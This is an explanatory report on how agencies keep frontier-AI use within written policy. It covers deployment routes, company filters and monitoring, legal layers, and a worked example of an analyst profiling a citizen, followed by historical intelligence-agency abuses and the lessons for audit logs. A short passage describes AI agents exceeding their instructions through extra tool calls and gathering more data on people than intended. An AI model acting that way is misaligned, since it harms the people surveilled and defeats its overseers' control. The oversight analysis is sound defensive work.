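# Keeping Government Use of Frontier AI Within Written Policy: Rules, Access Controls, Audit Logs and Oversight

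## What has to be controlled, and who controls it

Government agencies now use frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, for work ranging from travel paperwork to analysing foreign intelligence. Private companies usually build these models, which often run on computers the agency does not own. An agency's written policy is its written rules for using them, which come from statutes, presidential orders, its own directives and its contract with the company. A use is authorised when a named rule permits it for a stated purpose and the person is entitled to use the model that way.

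Keeping use within policy depends on controlling four things: the model and any filters around it, the prompts (the requests people type and the documents they attach), the data the model can search, and the logs of who did what and when. One institution rarely controls all four, and who controls each depends mostly on where the model runs.

### How much use there is

US federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. Brookings's *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses for 2025, 69% more than in 2024 and five times the 2023 figure. Clearer reporting instructions probably explain part of the growth. Agencies report on themselves and leave out uses they cannot publish. The inventories also cover every kind of AI, so a machine-learning tool that sorts threat reports at an FBI field office counts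 the same as a frontier model.

Agencies marked 445 of the uses in the 2025 inventory as "high-impact", which means that the AI's output serves as the principal basis for an outcome. They must supply information on testing, impact assessment, monitoring and appeals for these uses. Brookings found that some of this information was missing for more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation. The safeguards may still exist, but an outsider cannot tell from the inventory.

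The military counts the people who use AI instead of the uses. The Pentagon opened a platform called GenAI.mil in December 2025, and in May 2026 it announced that over 1.3 million personnel had used it. In five months they had written tens of millions of prompts and deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps by using other software. By the start of July the platform had almost 1.7 million users, according to Kelley (2026) in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok model joined Google's Gemini on the platform at the end of August, and the Pentagon plans to open it to more than 3 million people (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

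All of that work is unclassified. The May announcement also covered agreements with eight companies to put AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use": SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. An early report by Noury for Military Times lists seven, without Oracle. The announcement includes no usage figure for those networks.

Under the White House's executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), agencies now write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI", so anyone searching for recent US documents needs to use both sets of terms. The full text, printed in the Hindustan Times article *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, uses the existing statutory definition of AI, so for now the new term covers the same systems. Older regulations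 and contracts keep their wording. The president's science adviser has 60 days to propose a new statutory definition, and the two terms could then cover different systems.

### Three routes to a model

The simplest route is the company's public cloud. An agency employee uses more or less the same commercial service as any private customer. The company runs the model on servers it controls, and its systems log the prompts sent there. The agency has whatever its own network and accounts record.

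When an agency uses a company's commercial model, the company can monitor that use and step in. The best public description comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in a lawsuit that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, brought against the Pentagon and other agencies. According to the order, the commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect, in real time, activity that Anthropic considers harmful, and that can sometimes intervene. Safeguards built for the general public will also stop some legitimate government work. In 2025, the commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission.

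A government-only cloud runs in facilities that its operator reserves for government customers. Oracle, for example, runs ten government cloud regions for customers whose data ranges from unclassified to Top Secret (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*). The Pentagon grades these environments by "Impact Level", and GenAI.mil runs at Level 5, the highest grade for sensitive data that is still unclassified. The operator is often a different firm from the model's maker, in which case the agency and both firms share the system, and their contracts determine who may read the logs. The grade covers only how the cloud protects data, so outsiders cannot use it to judge whether the agency's own staff follow policy once they have logged in.

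Classified networks are the remaining route. Level 6 covers secret data, and Breaking Defense (2026) describes Level 7 as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. On these networks, the company may have no view of how its model is used. Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic told a federal appeals court it has no visibility into its model and no "kill switch" after deployment, though the Pentagon can test a model beforehand. The California court found the same about Claude Gov, the version for national security users. Claude Gov has one limited monitoring safeguard, which gives prompts a risk score. Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the safeguard cannot change what the model does.

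OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a different arrangement for the same kind of network. The company runs and updates the filters itself on a classified cloud and keeps security-cleared staff involved, so that it can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its limits. If that works as described, a classified network need not shut the company out. But the evidence for this arrangement is weaker than the evidence that Anthropic lacks access. The government at first justified its measures against Anthropic by claiming that the company had backdoor access, then backed away from the claim in court, which makes Anthropic's lack of access about as well established as such a fact can be. The evidence for OpenAI's arrangement comes only from the company's own account and the contract excerpts it chose to publish.

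| Route | Who runs the model | Who holds prompts and logs | What the model's maker can see and stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public cloud | The model's maker | The maker, plus the agency's own network records | It sees requests, and its filters can block some |
| Government-only cloud | Often a separate cloud operator | Operator and agency, as the contracts divide them | Whatever the contracts allow |
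| Classified network | The agency or a cleared contractor | Mainly the agency | Nothing in Anthropic's case; by its own account, OpenAI runs and updates filters |

The Pentagon no longer uses Claude. Anthropic had refused to drop its two contractual bans, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, an appeals court in Washington upheld that designation on 25 September 2026, but the California ruling against the government's broader restrictions still stands. The findings about who could see what are still useful, because few other companies have had to describe their classified deployments in court.

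### The layers of written policy, and which one wins

OpenAI's contract names most of the layers. The Constitution is at the top, and the contract cites its Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. Statutes come next, such as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. Presidential orders follow, including Executive Order 12333, the standing order on intelligence work. National security memoranda such as NSPM-11 belong at about the same level. The agency's own directives are below these, such as Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. The last layers are the contract with the company and the company's usage policy.

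When the government's own rules conflict, the higher one generally prevails. As is usual, the renaming order requires agencies to carry it out "consistent with applicable law" and leaves intact the powers that statutes give them. In the Anthropic case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth's directive barring defence contractors from any business with the company exceeded his statutory powers, and that the government's measures violated the First and Fifth Amendments.

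A contract can prohibit uses of a model that the law allows, though it cannot authorize illegal ones. If an agency's use is lawful but breaches the contract, the supplier's main remedy is to terminate the contract, which is the remedy OpenAI names. The supplier's usage policy binds the agency only to the extent that the contract incorporates it. The usage policy Anthropic agreed to for Pentagon work was looser than its commercial one and allowed some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. The court called it a "purely contractual limit" because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it.

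This is why the phrase "any lawful use" caused so much trouble in 2026. On 9 January Hegseth instructed that every Pentagon contract for AI services must allow such use. A contract with only those terms adds no restrictions beyond the law. The remaining limits come from statutes and orders, which the government can amend, and from directives, which the agency can rewrite or waive. OpenAI says its contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes cannot loosen it. But the clauses it has published give an edition date only for the weapons directive. They cite the surveillance laws by name, without showing what ties them to their current text.

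An outsider may be unable to enforce even the rule that prevails. The renaming order, like many executive orders, ends with a standard paragraph under which it creates no right enforceable in court against the United States. An outsider who catches an agency breaking such an order will usually need a statutory or constitutional claim to get before a judge. A private citizen is also not a party to the contract.

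### Four ways use leaves policy

In individual misuse, an employee acts alone, as in the familiar case of someone who looks up a former partner or a neighbour. The agency's leaders want to stop it, so the people who set permissions and read logs have their superiors' support.

In directed misuse, superiors order the use, encourage it or knowingly tolerate it, so the staff who run the controls answer to the people who want the rule broken. Intelligence services have a record of both individual and directed misuse. An agency can deal with much individual misuse itself, but directed misuse calls for a log that the agency's leaders cannot alter and a reviewer they cannot dismiss.

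Officials can also comply with the letter of a rule by interpreting it in a way few outsiders would expect, sometimes in a secret legal opinion. OpenAI's original contract barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, and a lawyer could argue that this allows monitoring under any constraint at all. An amendment of March 2026 bars "deliberate" tracking and says the system shall not be "intentionally" used for domestic surveillance, which leaves open what happens to information about Americans that turns up during a search for someone else. These readings are possible, but it is not known whether anyone has adopted them, and OpenAI reports that the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal. The public inventories show how much a change in wording can affect which uses a rule covers. In 2024 the strictest reporting rules covered AI that would "control or significantly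 influence" an outcome; in 2025 they covered AI that formed the outcome's "principal basis". Brookings matched the uses that appeared in both years and found 32 that had lost the stricter label, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, the stated reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

Finally, an agent can exceed its instructions without anyone deciding to break a rule. It works through tool calls, each a single action such as searching a database or sending a message, and it may make more of them than its user intended. Anthropic warned the Pentagon that surveillance work with Claude could result in "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". Anthropic based this judgement on training and testing its model, and the court record describes no such incident. However, the court listed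 as undisputed that these models can depart from their makers' goals, and that the risk grows when they act with little supervision.

### One request, followed through

Suppose an analyst in a military intelligence office uses a model that can search the office's databases. She asks it for a profile of a named American citizen, including his associates, travel and political views. The prompt could read the same whether he is the subject of an approved inquiry or is her landlord and she is looking him up for personal reasons.

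The login is the earliest place to stop her. The network checks who she is, and an access control determines whether her account may use this model, and with which data. If her job involves only foreign shipping, her account should not have access to records about Americans. The system could then require a case number and a legal basis before it accepts a request about a US citizen. She can lie, but her false statement will be on file, and a reviewer can compare it with the real case list.

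Next, the prompt reaches whatever filter the route provides. On a public cloud, the company's filter might block it and keep a record. On Claude Gov, the prompt would have received a risk score that Anthropic could not see, and the model would have continued. Under the arrangement OpenAI describes, a company-run filter could intervene even on a classified network. The model itself may also refuse, but it has only her words to go on and cannot check whether the inquiry is genuine.

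If nothing blocks the request, the model starts searching. Each database can apply its own permissions and keep its own log, which gives investigators a record separate from the model's. The database log identifies the analyst only if the model searches under her identity. If the model uses a shared account, the log shows just the software, and someone has to match the times to find the person.

Then the model combines what it found, and permissions on individual records no longer help. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom imagines a system that holds maintenance schedules, supply data, readiness data and deployment plans, each properly protected. When someone asks which units will struggle over the next 60 days, the system produces an assessment of military weakness that no single document contained.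 Lee's case is hypothetical and his firm sells security products, but the same mechanism applies to the profile. Travel records, purchases and contacts can together reveal a person's politics or illness even if no file states either. A check on the finished text might catch that, as might a supervisor who reads the profile and asks why it exists.

After that, the profile will be discovered only if someone looks. An auditor may search the logs for the names of Americans, or draw a sample that happens to include this case. An inspector general, the official who investigates an agency from within and reports to Congress, may ask for the records. The citizen will probably never complain, because no one tells him the profile was made.

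Different checks fail in different versions of this case. If the analyst's commander ordered the profile, her permissions are in order, the case number is real, and the auditor may report to the same commander. The remaining checks are those outside the chain of command: an inspector general, a court, a committee of Congress, and the company's filter if the route has one. If a secret legal opinion approved such profiles, even an inspector general may find the paperwork complete, and only someone who can read the opinion can dispute it. If the analyst had asked only about a foreign shipping firm, and the agent had followed a name in the files to the citizen, her prompt would look innocent to every reviewer, and only the record of the agent's tool calls would show that it had gone too far.

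## How intelligence services have acted outside their orders

Most public knowledge of intelligence services breaking their own rules comes from inquiries that followed a leak. On 22 December 1974 the New York Times printed Seymour Hersh's report that the CIA had run a large spying operation against the American anti-war movement. The CIA historian Gerald Haines writes in *Looking for a Rogue Elephant* that the charges stunned the White House and Congress. President Ford appointed a commission under Vice President Nelson Rockefeller, and in 1975 the Senate and the House opened inquiries under Senator Frank Church and Representative Otis Pike. Courts, inspectors general and a Canadian commission have since documented more cases. All of these cases were eventually uncovered, so they can't be used to estimate how often intelligence services break their rules without being discovered.

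### The shellfish toxin

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce, the following February. A memorandum of 20 February 1970, addressed to CIA director Richard Helms among others, announced that the United States would stop stockpiling toxins. Since 1952 the CIA had worked with the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, which kept poisons for the agency's possible use. Only two or three CIA officers at a time had access to the project. On 20 May 1975, more than five years after the order, CIA staff found about 11 grams of shellfish toxin and 8 milligrams of cobra venom in a little-used vault in a CIA building.

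In testimony printed in the Church Committee's *Unauthorized Storage of Toxic Agents* (1976), William Colby, who was CIA director by 1975, said that a branch chief had moved the toxin out of Fort Detrick in 1970 on his own decision, after talking to the officer in charge of the project. The toxin had been so hard and expensive to isolate that the branch chief saw no sense in destroying it. The two men told nobody, not even their immediate superior. When that superior later told the branch chief to have Fort Detrick destroy the CIA's materials, the branch chief passed on the instruction but left out the toxin, which the CIA already had. Time's *Of Dart Guns and Poisons* identifies him as Nathan Gordon, who had headed the CIA's Chemistry Branch.

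The Army was listing its own stocks at about the same time, but its inventory could not cover a poison stored in a CIA vault. Robert Andrews, a Pentagon official, told the Church Committee that a January 1970 directive required Fort Detrick's laboratories to list their biological agents, and that later messages added toxins.

Helms and his deputy Thomas Karamessines testified that they had agreed the CIA must comply. Karamessines said he told Sidney Gottlieb, who ran the agency's technical division, to send any such materials back for destruction, and that Gottlieb reported having done so. None of this was put in writing. Gordon told the Church Committee that he had never heard of an instruction from either man to destroy the stock. He had inferred the President's policy from the newspapers. Helms defended the lack of written records, saying that an agreement with colleagues he had known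 for years was "as good as writing it in letters of blood" and that an intelligence organisation that had to write everything down would "come to a resounding halt". When Church asked who had told him the toxins were gone, Helms said he had read it in the newspapers.

Gordon also argued that the order covered the Defense Department and not the CIA, and that shellfish toxin was not a chemical or biological weapon as the order used the term. Helms rejected the first argument and said he lacked the expertise to judge the second. The memorandum did leave some room for the first argument, because it referred to a review of US "military programs" for toxins. Its drafters may not have known that the CIA had any. Helms did not recall mentioning the CIA's toxins to Nixon, Henry Kissinger or the study group that prepared the policy, and he said the CIA would not normally have told such a group about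 a secret activity.

The case came to light because Colby, the CIA's director, had repeatedly told staff to report any past activity that might now look questionable. In April 1975 an officer with no direct part in the project mentioned the link with Fort Detrick. People familiar with the project thought the poisons had been destroyed, but no record confirmed it, so the CIA searched its storerooms. The search uncovered the violation after five years, and the CIA itself reported it to the White House and Congress.

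If this testimony is accurate, two middle-ranking officers defied their superiors, which is individual misuse even though neither man gained from it. Helms called the episode "an aberration". But he and Karamessines had a clear motive to say they had given the order, and there is no document to check their account against.

### The programmes left out of the Huston Plan

On 5 June 1970 President Nixon asked the heads of the FBI, the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, and the Defense Intelligence Agency to report on how to improve intelligence on domestic protesters. They signed a 43-page report within three weeks. Tom Charles Huston, a White House aide, chose the options that would loosen the rules most. The agencies would be allowed to monitor Americans' international communications, open their international mail and break into dissenters' homes, and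 they would increase electronic surveillance and watch students more closely. Nixon's adviser H. R. Haldeman confirmed the President's approval on 14 July. Huston sent the new rules to the agencies on 23 July, and the White House recalled them four days later.

The Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) reconstructed these events from more than 40 interviews and from documents, including Nixon's papers. Its main finding was that some of the methods were already in use. The CIA had been opening Americans' international mail for years, and the NSA was using "watch lists" from other agencies to pick Americans' messages out of its intercepts. The directors mentioned neither programme in their report. When Nixon considered whether to permit mail opening, apparently no one had told him that the CIA was already doing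 it.

After the recall, the CIA went on opening mail, and the watch list kept growing until 1973. The FBI lowered the minimum age of its campus informants, and in 1971 it resumed having postal workers record what was written on the outside of people's letters. In March 1971 Helms and the NSA's director, Noel Gayler, asked the Attorney General to relax restrictions that Nixon had left in place.

Some of this was not disobedience. The White House asked for the permanent interagency committee that the agencies set up in December 1970, which closely resembled one in the report. Recalling Huston's memorandum withdrew new permissions but did not order anyone to stop an existing programme, and the White House could hardly have stopped programmes it had not heard of. The stronger charges are that the agencies broke the law and hid programmes from the President. The Senate's Watergate inquiry revealed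 the plan in 1973, but not the concealment, which Church's investigators later discovered.

The mail programmes show how such a practice can grow. According to the Rockefeller Commission, the CIA's Office of Security began by measuring the flow of mail from the Soviet Union in 1952. It then proposed recording the outside of every envelope from the Soviet Union that passed through New York, and asked that the director be told. The CIA began opening letters later. The Church Committee found that the CIA and the FBI ran twelve mail-opening programmes between 1940 and 1973, one of which covered more than 215,000 communications. The longest lasted 26 years. Federal statutes made it a crime to obstruct or open mail, and no exception covered these programmes. By 1971 CIA officers were writing memoranda, later listed among the Church Committee's exhibits, about how to handle letters to and from elected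 officials.

Some senior officials outside the CIA knew something about its mail opening. J. Edward Day, who became Postmaster General in 1961, testified in the Church Committee's *Mail Opening* hearings that when CIA director Allen Dulles came to tell him something very secret, he asked whether he had to know about it. The New York programme ended in February 1973 because William Cotter, the chief postal inspector, would not continue cooperating without approval from higher up. He could stop the programme because the CIA needed the Post Office's help to get the letters.

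Under Project SHAMROCK, three telegraph companies began giving copies of international telegrams to the NSA's predecessors in 1945, and later to the NSA itself. The companies asked for assurances that they would not be prosecuted, and the Secretary of Defense gave them some in 1947. They kept handing over telegrams until 1975. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* concluded that the NSA had violated the Communications Act of 1934 by obtaining millions of Americans' telegrams that had nothing to do with foreign targets.

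MINARET was the NSA's name for its watch-list work. The committee was less sure that MINARET was illegal, calling its lawfulness questionable. The NSA's 1969 charter for the programme told staff to keep the agency's name off the reports they sent out, so officials who received them could not easily tell where they came from. Attorney General Elliot Richardson objected to the watch-list work in October 1973, and the NSA stopped it. The public learned of both programmes in 1975.

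### Police services that disrupted political groups

The FBI's COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", ran from 1956 to 1971. Agents tried to damage political organisations as well as watch them. They sent anonymous letters to break up marriages and friendships, tried to get people fired, and spread false accusations that members were informers. Their targets included communists, the Ku Klux Klan, black activists such as Martin Luther King Jr. and the student left. The Church Committee's report on the programme includes a section headed "Legal Restrictions Were Ignored".

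FBI headquarters ran COINTELPRO under the director, J. Edgar Hoover. It approved or refused field offices' proposals in writing, which left extensive records. Attorneys general and White House officials received only partial accounts. An internal auditor with full access could have read every proposal, but would have reported to Hoover, who had approved them. The files became public because burglars broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, in March 1971 and mailed what they found to newspapers and members of Congress. Hoover ended the programme weeks later. Carl Stern, a television reporter, then sued for documents that explained the name COINTELPRO.

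Under a procedure called "Do Not File", FBI headquarters kept authorisations for break-ins out of its central records, and field offices destroyed their copies after the next inspection. Hoover ended the break-ins in July 1966, in a note on the memorandum that described this procedure. The Senate learned of the procedure because the memorandum survived.

In the early 1970s the Security Service of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police burned down a barn in Quebec to prevent a meeting there, broke into the office of a left-wing news agency in Montreal, and secretly copied the membership list of the Parti Québécois, a legal political party. Its officers also opened mail. In 1976 a former member of the force mentioned the break-in while testifying at his trial over a bombing. The next year the federal government appointed a commission under Justice David McDonald. In 1981 the commission reported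 that the lawbreaking was an institutional practice, and that senior officers had accepted it and kept ministers poorly informed. It recommended taking security intelligence away from the police, and in 1984 Parliament created a civilian agency, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS).

### Destroyed records and a searched network

In October 1984 Congress barred agencies involved in intelligence from spending money on the Contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government. The staff of the National Security Council, the President's foreign-policy office, took over supporting them. Oliver North ran the operation under two successive national security advisers, Robert McFarlane and John Poindexter. He paid for part of it with profits from secret arms sales to Iran that contradicted the government's stated policy. Nicaraguan troops shot down a supply plane in October 1986, and a Lebanese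 magazine reported the arms sales a month later.

As investigators closed in, North shredded papers, and Poindexter tore up a document in which President Reagan had retroactively approved an arms shipment. Both men deleted messages from the office's computer system, Poindexter more than 5,000 of them. But the computer staff had made routine backup tapes, and investigators recovered the messages from those. The messages became some of the best evidence in the case, partly because the people who wrote them had not expected outsiders to read them.

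In 2002 CIA officers videotaped the questioning of two prisoners at a secret site, including the use of waterboarding. In November 2005 Jose Rodriguez, the head of the clandestine service, ordered staff to destroy the 92 tapes. Senior government lawyers had advised against it. Courts had also ordered the government to preserve evidence about detainees, though whether those orders covered the tapes was later disputed. The agency's director learned of the destruction afterwards, and the public learned of it in December 2007. A special prosecutor investigated for almost three years but charged no one for destroying the tapes. The CIA's inspector general, who had viewed the tapes in 2003, wrote one of the few accounts of them from outside the unit that made them. He reported in 2004 that some were blank and that others did not cover all the sessions.

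The CIA had destroyed files before. Colby told the Church Committee that the agency destroyed records of its drug-testing programme, MKULTRA, in January 1973, shortly before Helms left. More papers turned up in 1977, and the senators who chaired the *1977 Senate Hearing on MKULTRA* wanted to know why earlier inquiries had not received them. The surviving papers were mostly financial records, which the CIA stored separately, so whoever cleared the programme's own files had missed them.

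In the 2014 case, CIA officials searched the working files of the Senate committee that oversees the agency. Staff of the Senate Intelligence Committee were writing a history of the CIA's interrogation programme on a network inside a CIA building, part of which was reserved for them. CIA officials suspected that the staff had obtained an internal CIA review they were not supposed to have, and searched the reserved part for it. Senator Dianne Feinstein made this public in March, and CIA director John Brennan denied it. In July the CIA's inspector general found that five employees, two of them lawyers, had improperly gained access to the Senate staff's files, and that some of the staff's email had also been searched. A board that Brennan convened later recommended no discipline, saying the access rules had never been clear.

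The CIA's inspector general found against his own agency within months. But he began his investigation after the CIA had told the committee's leaders about the search, and he could only recommend what to do next.

### MI5's unlawful data retention

Britain's domestic security service, MI5, must delete data collected under warrant once it no longer needs the data. In *Liberty and Privacy International v Security Service* (2023), the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance, found serious failures to do so from late 2014 onwards. The tribunal had MI5's minutes and board papers, so it could trace who knew what almost month by month.

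A minute of 18 November 2014 recorded that MI5 was keeping a vast amount of data it did not need. Eight days later the commissioner responsible for interception inspected MI5 and concluded that its level of compliance was good. In January 2016 staff found data in "ungoverned spaces" on one of its computer systems, and an undated paper compared much of the system to the "wild west". By March 2017 another paper stated that MI5 could not assure outsiders that it was handling information legally. In October 2018 the board was told directly that the systems were not handling data in accordance with the law. MI5 briefed the commissioner in February 2019, more than four years after the 2014 minute.

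The Home Office, the ministry that approves MI5's warrants, could have asked about MI5's compliance earlier. From December 2016 MI5's quarterly reports listed a "red" risk that the service was not complying with the law. The official in charge of oversight testified that he thought this meant MI5 might fail to comply in future. In October 2018 MI5 told the Home Office that the risk had fallen to "amber" and that it no longer needed to brief the commissioner. Later that month MI5's board received a written internal warning that the commissioner might refuse further warrants if he knew the state of MI5's compliance.

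The tribunal quoted a Canadian judge who had already objected to this way of describing illegality. In 2020, Justice Gleeson of the Federal Court ruled that CSIS had labelled plainly illegal activity a "high legal risk", which let managers weigh the illegality against the benefits of an operation. He wrote that if the statute does not authorise an activity, "there is no room to balance interests".

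Privacy International's *Landmark ruling exposes years of rule breaking by MI5* (2023) says that "at its highest levels, MI5 disregarded the law". The tribunal called the delay a serious misjudgement and found no evidence that any officer had tried to hide information. Its findings of fact support a harsher view than "serious misjudgement", since the board had the warnings in writing and chose for months not to pass them on. According to a later ruling of the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the tribunal also held that MI5 had failed, in an earlier case, to tell it about some of its mishandling of bulk data, and the claimants then applied to reopen that case.

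The consequences were mild. The tribunal declared that the Home Secretary had issued warrants unlawfully between late 2014 and April 2019, but it did not cancel them or order MI5 to delete the data. It accepted that either step would damage national security, and it thought it would be impractical to work out which warrants were affected. It blamed no individual. In its view, the commissioner had already provided an effective remedy in 2019 by repeatedly inspecting the systems and threatening to stop approving warrants.

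### Rogue agencies or obedient ones

In 1975 Senator Church raised the possibility that the CIA had behaved like a "rogue elephant", outside its superiors' control. The Pike Committee concluded instead that the CIA had done what presidents and their national security advisers wanted. *CI in the Turbulent 1960s and 1970s* recounts that the House kept the committee's report secret, but the Village Voice printed a leaked copy in February 1976.

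Church opened his public hearings with the shellfish toxin, the CIA case that best fits his theory. CIA employees did not carry out an order from the President. But the case was small, and according to testimony, their superiors would have stopped them. The concealment of 1970 is better evidence for Church because it involved the heads of the agencies, who let Nixon consider permitting mail opening without telling him it was already under way.

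Pike's conclusion was based largely on covert action abroad, but much of the domestic record fits it too. Presidents Johnson and Nixon both pressed the agencies to find foreign influence behind the protests. When the evidence was thin, Nixon's staff blamed the agencies and demanded more collection, according to the Church Committee. In Iran-Contra, the President's staff did the work Congress had forbidden the intelligence agencies to do.

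The two theories answer somewhat different questions. Presidents usually wanted the results, which supports Pike's theory. Agency leaders often chose the methods and kept quiet about them, which is closer to what Church feared. Neither theory explains much about MI5, whose managers were neither defying nor obeying a minister when they let a known breach continue because fixing it was difficult and reporting it was risky.

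The evidence is also biased because the executive branch controlled most of it, which made a president's orders harder to find than an agency's breaches. The Church Committee was the first congressional inquiry to see records of the National Security Council's proceedings. But the National Security Archive's *Church Committee Faced White House Attempts to Curb CIA Probe* describes how Ford's White House made the CIA get its approval for proposed answers to Congress, to keep investigators away from the most sensitive records.

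Some orders left no record because officials who wanted a president to be able to deny an operation spoke in hints, took no notes and avoided asking him for a clear decision. Church's committee took more than 8,000 pages of testimony on plots to kill foreign leaders but could not establish how far up the authority went. Time reported that Richard Bissell, once the CIA's head of covert operations, told a reporter the agency had looked into "the feasibility" of an action against the Congolese leader Patrice Lumumba, a phrase that leaves open whether anyone told him to do so.

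Deniability makes it hard to tell individual misuse from directed misuse. If a superior hints and a subordinate acts, the superior can later blame a rogue employee and the subordinate can claim to have followed orders, and both may believe what they say. Poindexter testified that he deliberately kept Reagan ignorant of the money going to the Contras so that the President could deny it. Reagan told the review board he had appointed that he had approved the first arms shipment in advance, then that he had not, and finally that he did not remember. Day's question to Dulles also created deniability, this time on the superior's initiative, because a superior who declines to know about a programme has neither approved it nor forbidden it. The Home Office unintentionally got a similar result by not following up on a red risk.

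The toxin case shows that unwritten orders can also fail when the superior wants the rule followed. If Helms had sent the Chemistry Branch a one-page written order, Gordon could not have relied on a newspaper's version of the policy, and Helms could have proved that he gave the order.

### What the cases imply for controls

Officials destroyed records that could embarrass them. North and Poindexter deleted their own messages. Rodriguez ran the service that had made the tapes he ordered destroyed. The FBI's field offices destroyed their own records of break-ins, and the CIA's drug-testing files were destroyed while the director who had overseen the programme was still in charge. A rule that stops ordinary users from deleting logs would have prevented few of these losses. The rule also has to cover their supervisors, the head of the agency and the political staff above the agency.

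Where evidence survived, someone else had usually kept a copy for a routine reason, such as backups or accounting. An agency that uses a frontier model could arrange this deliberately by sending a copy of its prompts and tool calls, as they happen, to a body that none of those officials controls. The 2014 search shows why overseers should also do their own work on a system that the agency they are examining does not run.

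Copies are no help if nobody wrote the order down. In the earlier example of the analyst and the citizen's profile, no log would show that her commander had suggested the profile in a corridor conversation. If the system also required her to enter the name of the person who authorised the request, the commander would know that his name was on file.

Internal checks could have dealt with some of these violations. A physical search of the CIA's vaults in 1970 would have found the toxin. MI5's staff repeatedly found the problem, but the board mishandled it. The British code of practice in force from 2018 gave the service ten working days to report an error, starting only once its internal processes had established that one had occurred. The period therefore did not begin while MI5 classed the matter as a risk. A duty to report *suspected* breaches, placed on the staff who find them as well as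 on the board, would have closed that gap.

Internal checks would not have stopped COINTELPRO, mail opening, SHAMROCK or the supply of the Contras, because the leaders of each organisation had approved or were running them. These programmes ended because of outside pressure or exposure: a postal official's refusal to cooperate, an Attorney General's objection, a burglary, a magazine report and the inquiries of 1975. Soon after those inquiries, Congress set up permanent intelligence committees, partly so that uncovering such programmes would not depend on luck.

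The government could not run these programmes without the postal inspector and the telegraph companies, much as it now depends on AI companies. The inspector stopped the programme that depended on him, but the telegraph companies cooperated for thirty years. A company's ability to refuse is therefore worth having, but unreliable as the only safeguard.

| Case | Order or law | Who departed from it | Who above them knew | What record existed | How it came out, and when |
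|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shellfish toxin | Nixon's 1970 decision to give up toxin stocks | Two mid-level CIA officers | Nobody, on the testimony | Oral orders and a few project files | A CIA search, after 5 years |
| Huston Plan | Approval withdrawn in July 1970; existing law | CIA, NSA and FBI | Agency heads; Nixon apparently did not know of the mail opening | A signed report that left out two programmes | Watergate inquiry, after 3 years; the omissions, after about 5 |
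| Mail opening | Federal postal statutes | CIA and FBI | Agency leaders; at least one Postmaster General had a hint | Internal memoranda | The 1975 inquiries, 35 years after the first programme began |
| SHAMROCK | Communications Act of 1934 | NSA and its predecessors, with three companies | A Secretary of Defense in 1947; later knowledge is unclear | Copies of telegrams | The 1975 inquiries, after 30 years |
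| MINARET | Unclear; the Church Committee called its lawfulness questionable | NSA, with agencies that supplied names | Agency heads | Reports without the NSA's name | The 1975 inquiries, about 8 years after it began |
| COINTELPRO | Constitutional rights and criminal law | FBI | Hoover approved it; attorneys general knew parts | Written proposals and approvals | A burglary, after 15 years |
| Iran-Contra | Congress's 1984 funding ban | National Security Council staff | Two national security advisers; Reagan's knowledge is disputed | Deleted messages, recovered from backups | A downed plane and a magazine, after 2 years |
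| Interrogation tapes | Court orders to preserve evidence, whose reach is disputed | Head of the CIA's clandestine service | The CIA's director, afterwards | The inspector general's description | Press reports, after 2 years |
| Senate staff files | Arrangement that reserved part of a network | Five CIA employees | Brennan's role is disputed | The inspector general's findings | Feinstein's speech, after about 2 months |
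| RCMP Security Service | Canadian criminal and postal law | Security Service officers | Senior officers; ministers poorly informed | Police files and testimony | A former officer's evidence in court, after about 4 years |
| MI5 data retention | Surveillance statutes of 2000 and 2016 | MI5 | Its board; the Home Office had general warnings | Minutes, board papers and risk registers | MI5's report to the commissioner, after just over 4 years |

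## Writing a policy that can be checked

A reviewer can find a breach in a log only if the rule defines what counts as one. It was possible to argue that Nixon's toxin order did not cover the CIA, and MI5's reporting deadline was loose enough to allow delay.

A rule is checkable if two reviewers working independently would reach the same answer about whether a log entry complies with it. Seven details usually make that possible. The rule names the person or role who may act and the data they may use. It describes the action in terms that a computer records, such as "searching" or "exporting", because logs don't record "surveilling" as an action. It sets a threshold beyond which the action needs permission, and it names who can approve it. It specifies the record that the person acting must leave. It also sets an expiry date, so that someone has to reconsider the permission.

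### "No mass surveillance", applied to one search

Most published bans on mass surveillance lack nearly all of these details. A January 2025 AI directive from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was more specific than most. According to FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance*, it barred unlawful or improper "systemic, indiscriminate, or large-scale monitoring, surveillance, or tracking of individuals".

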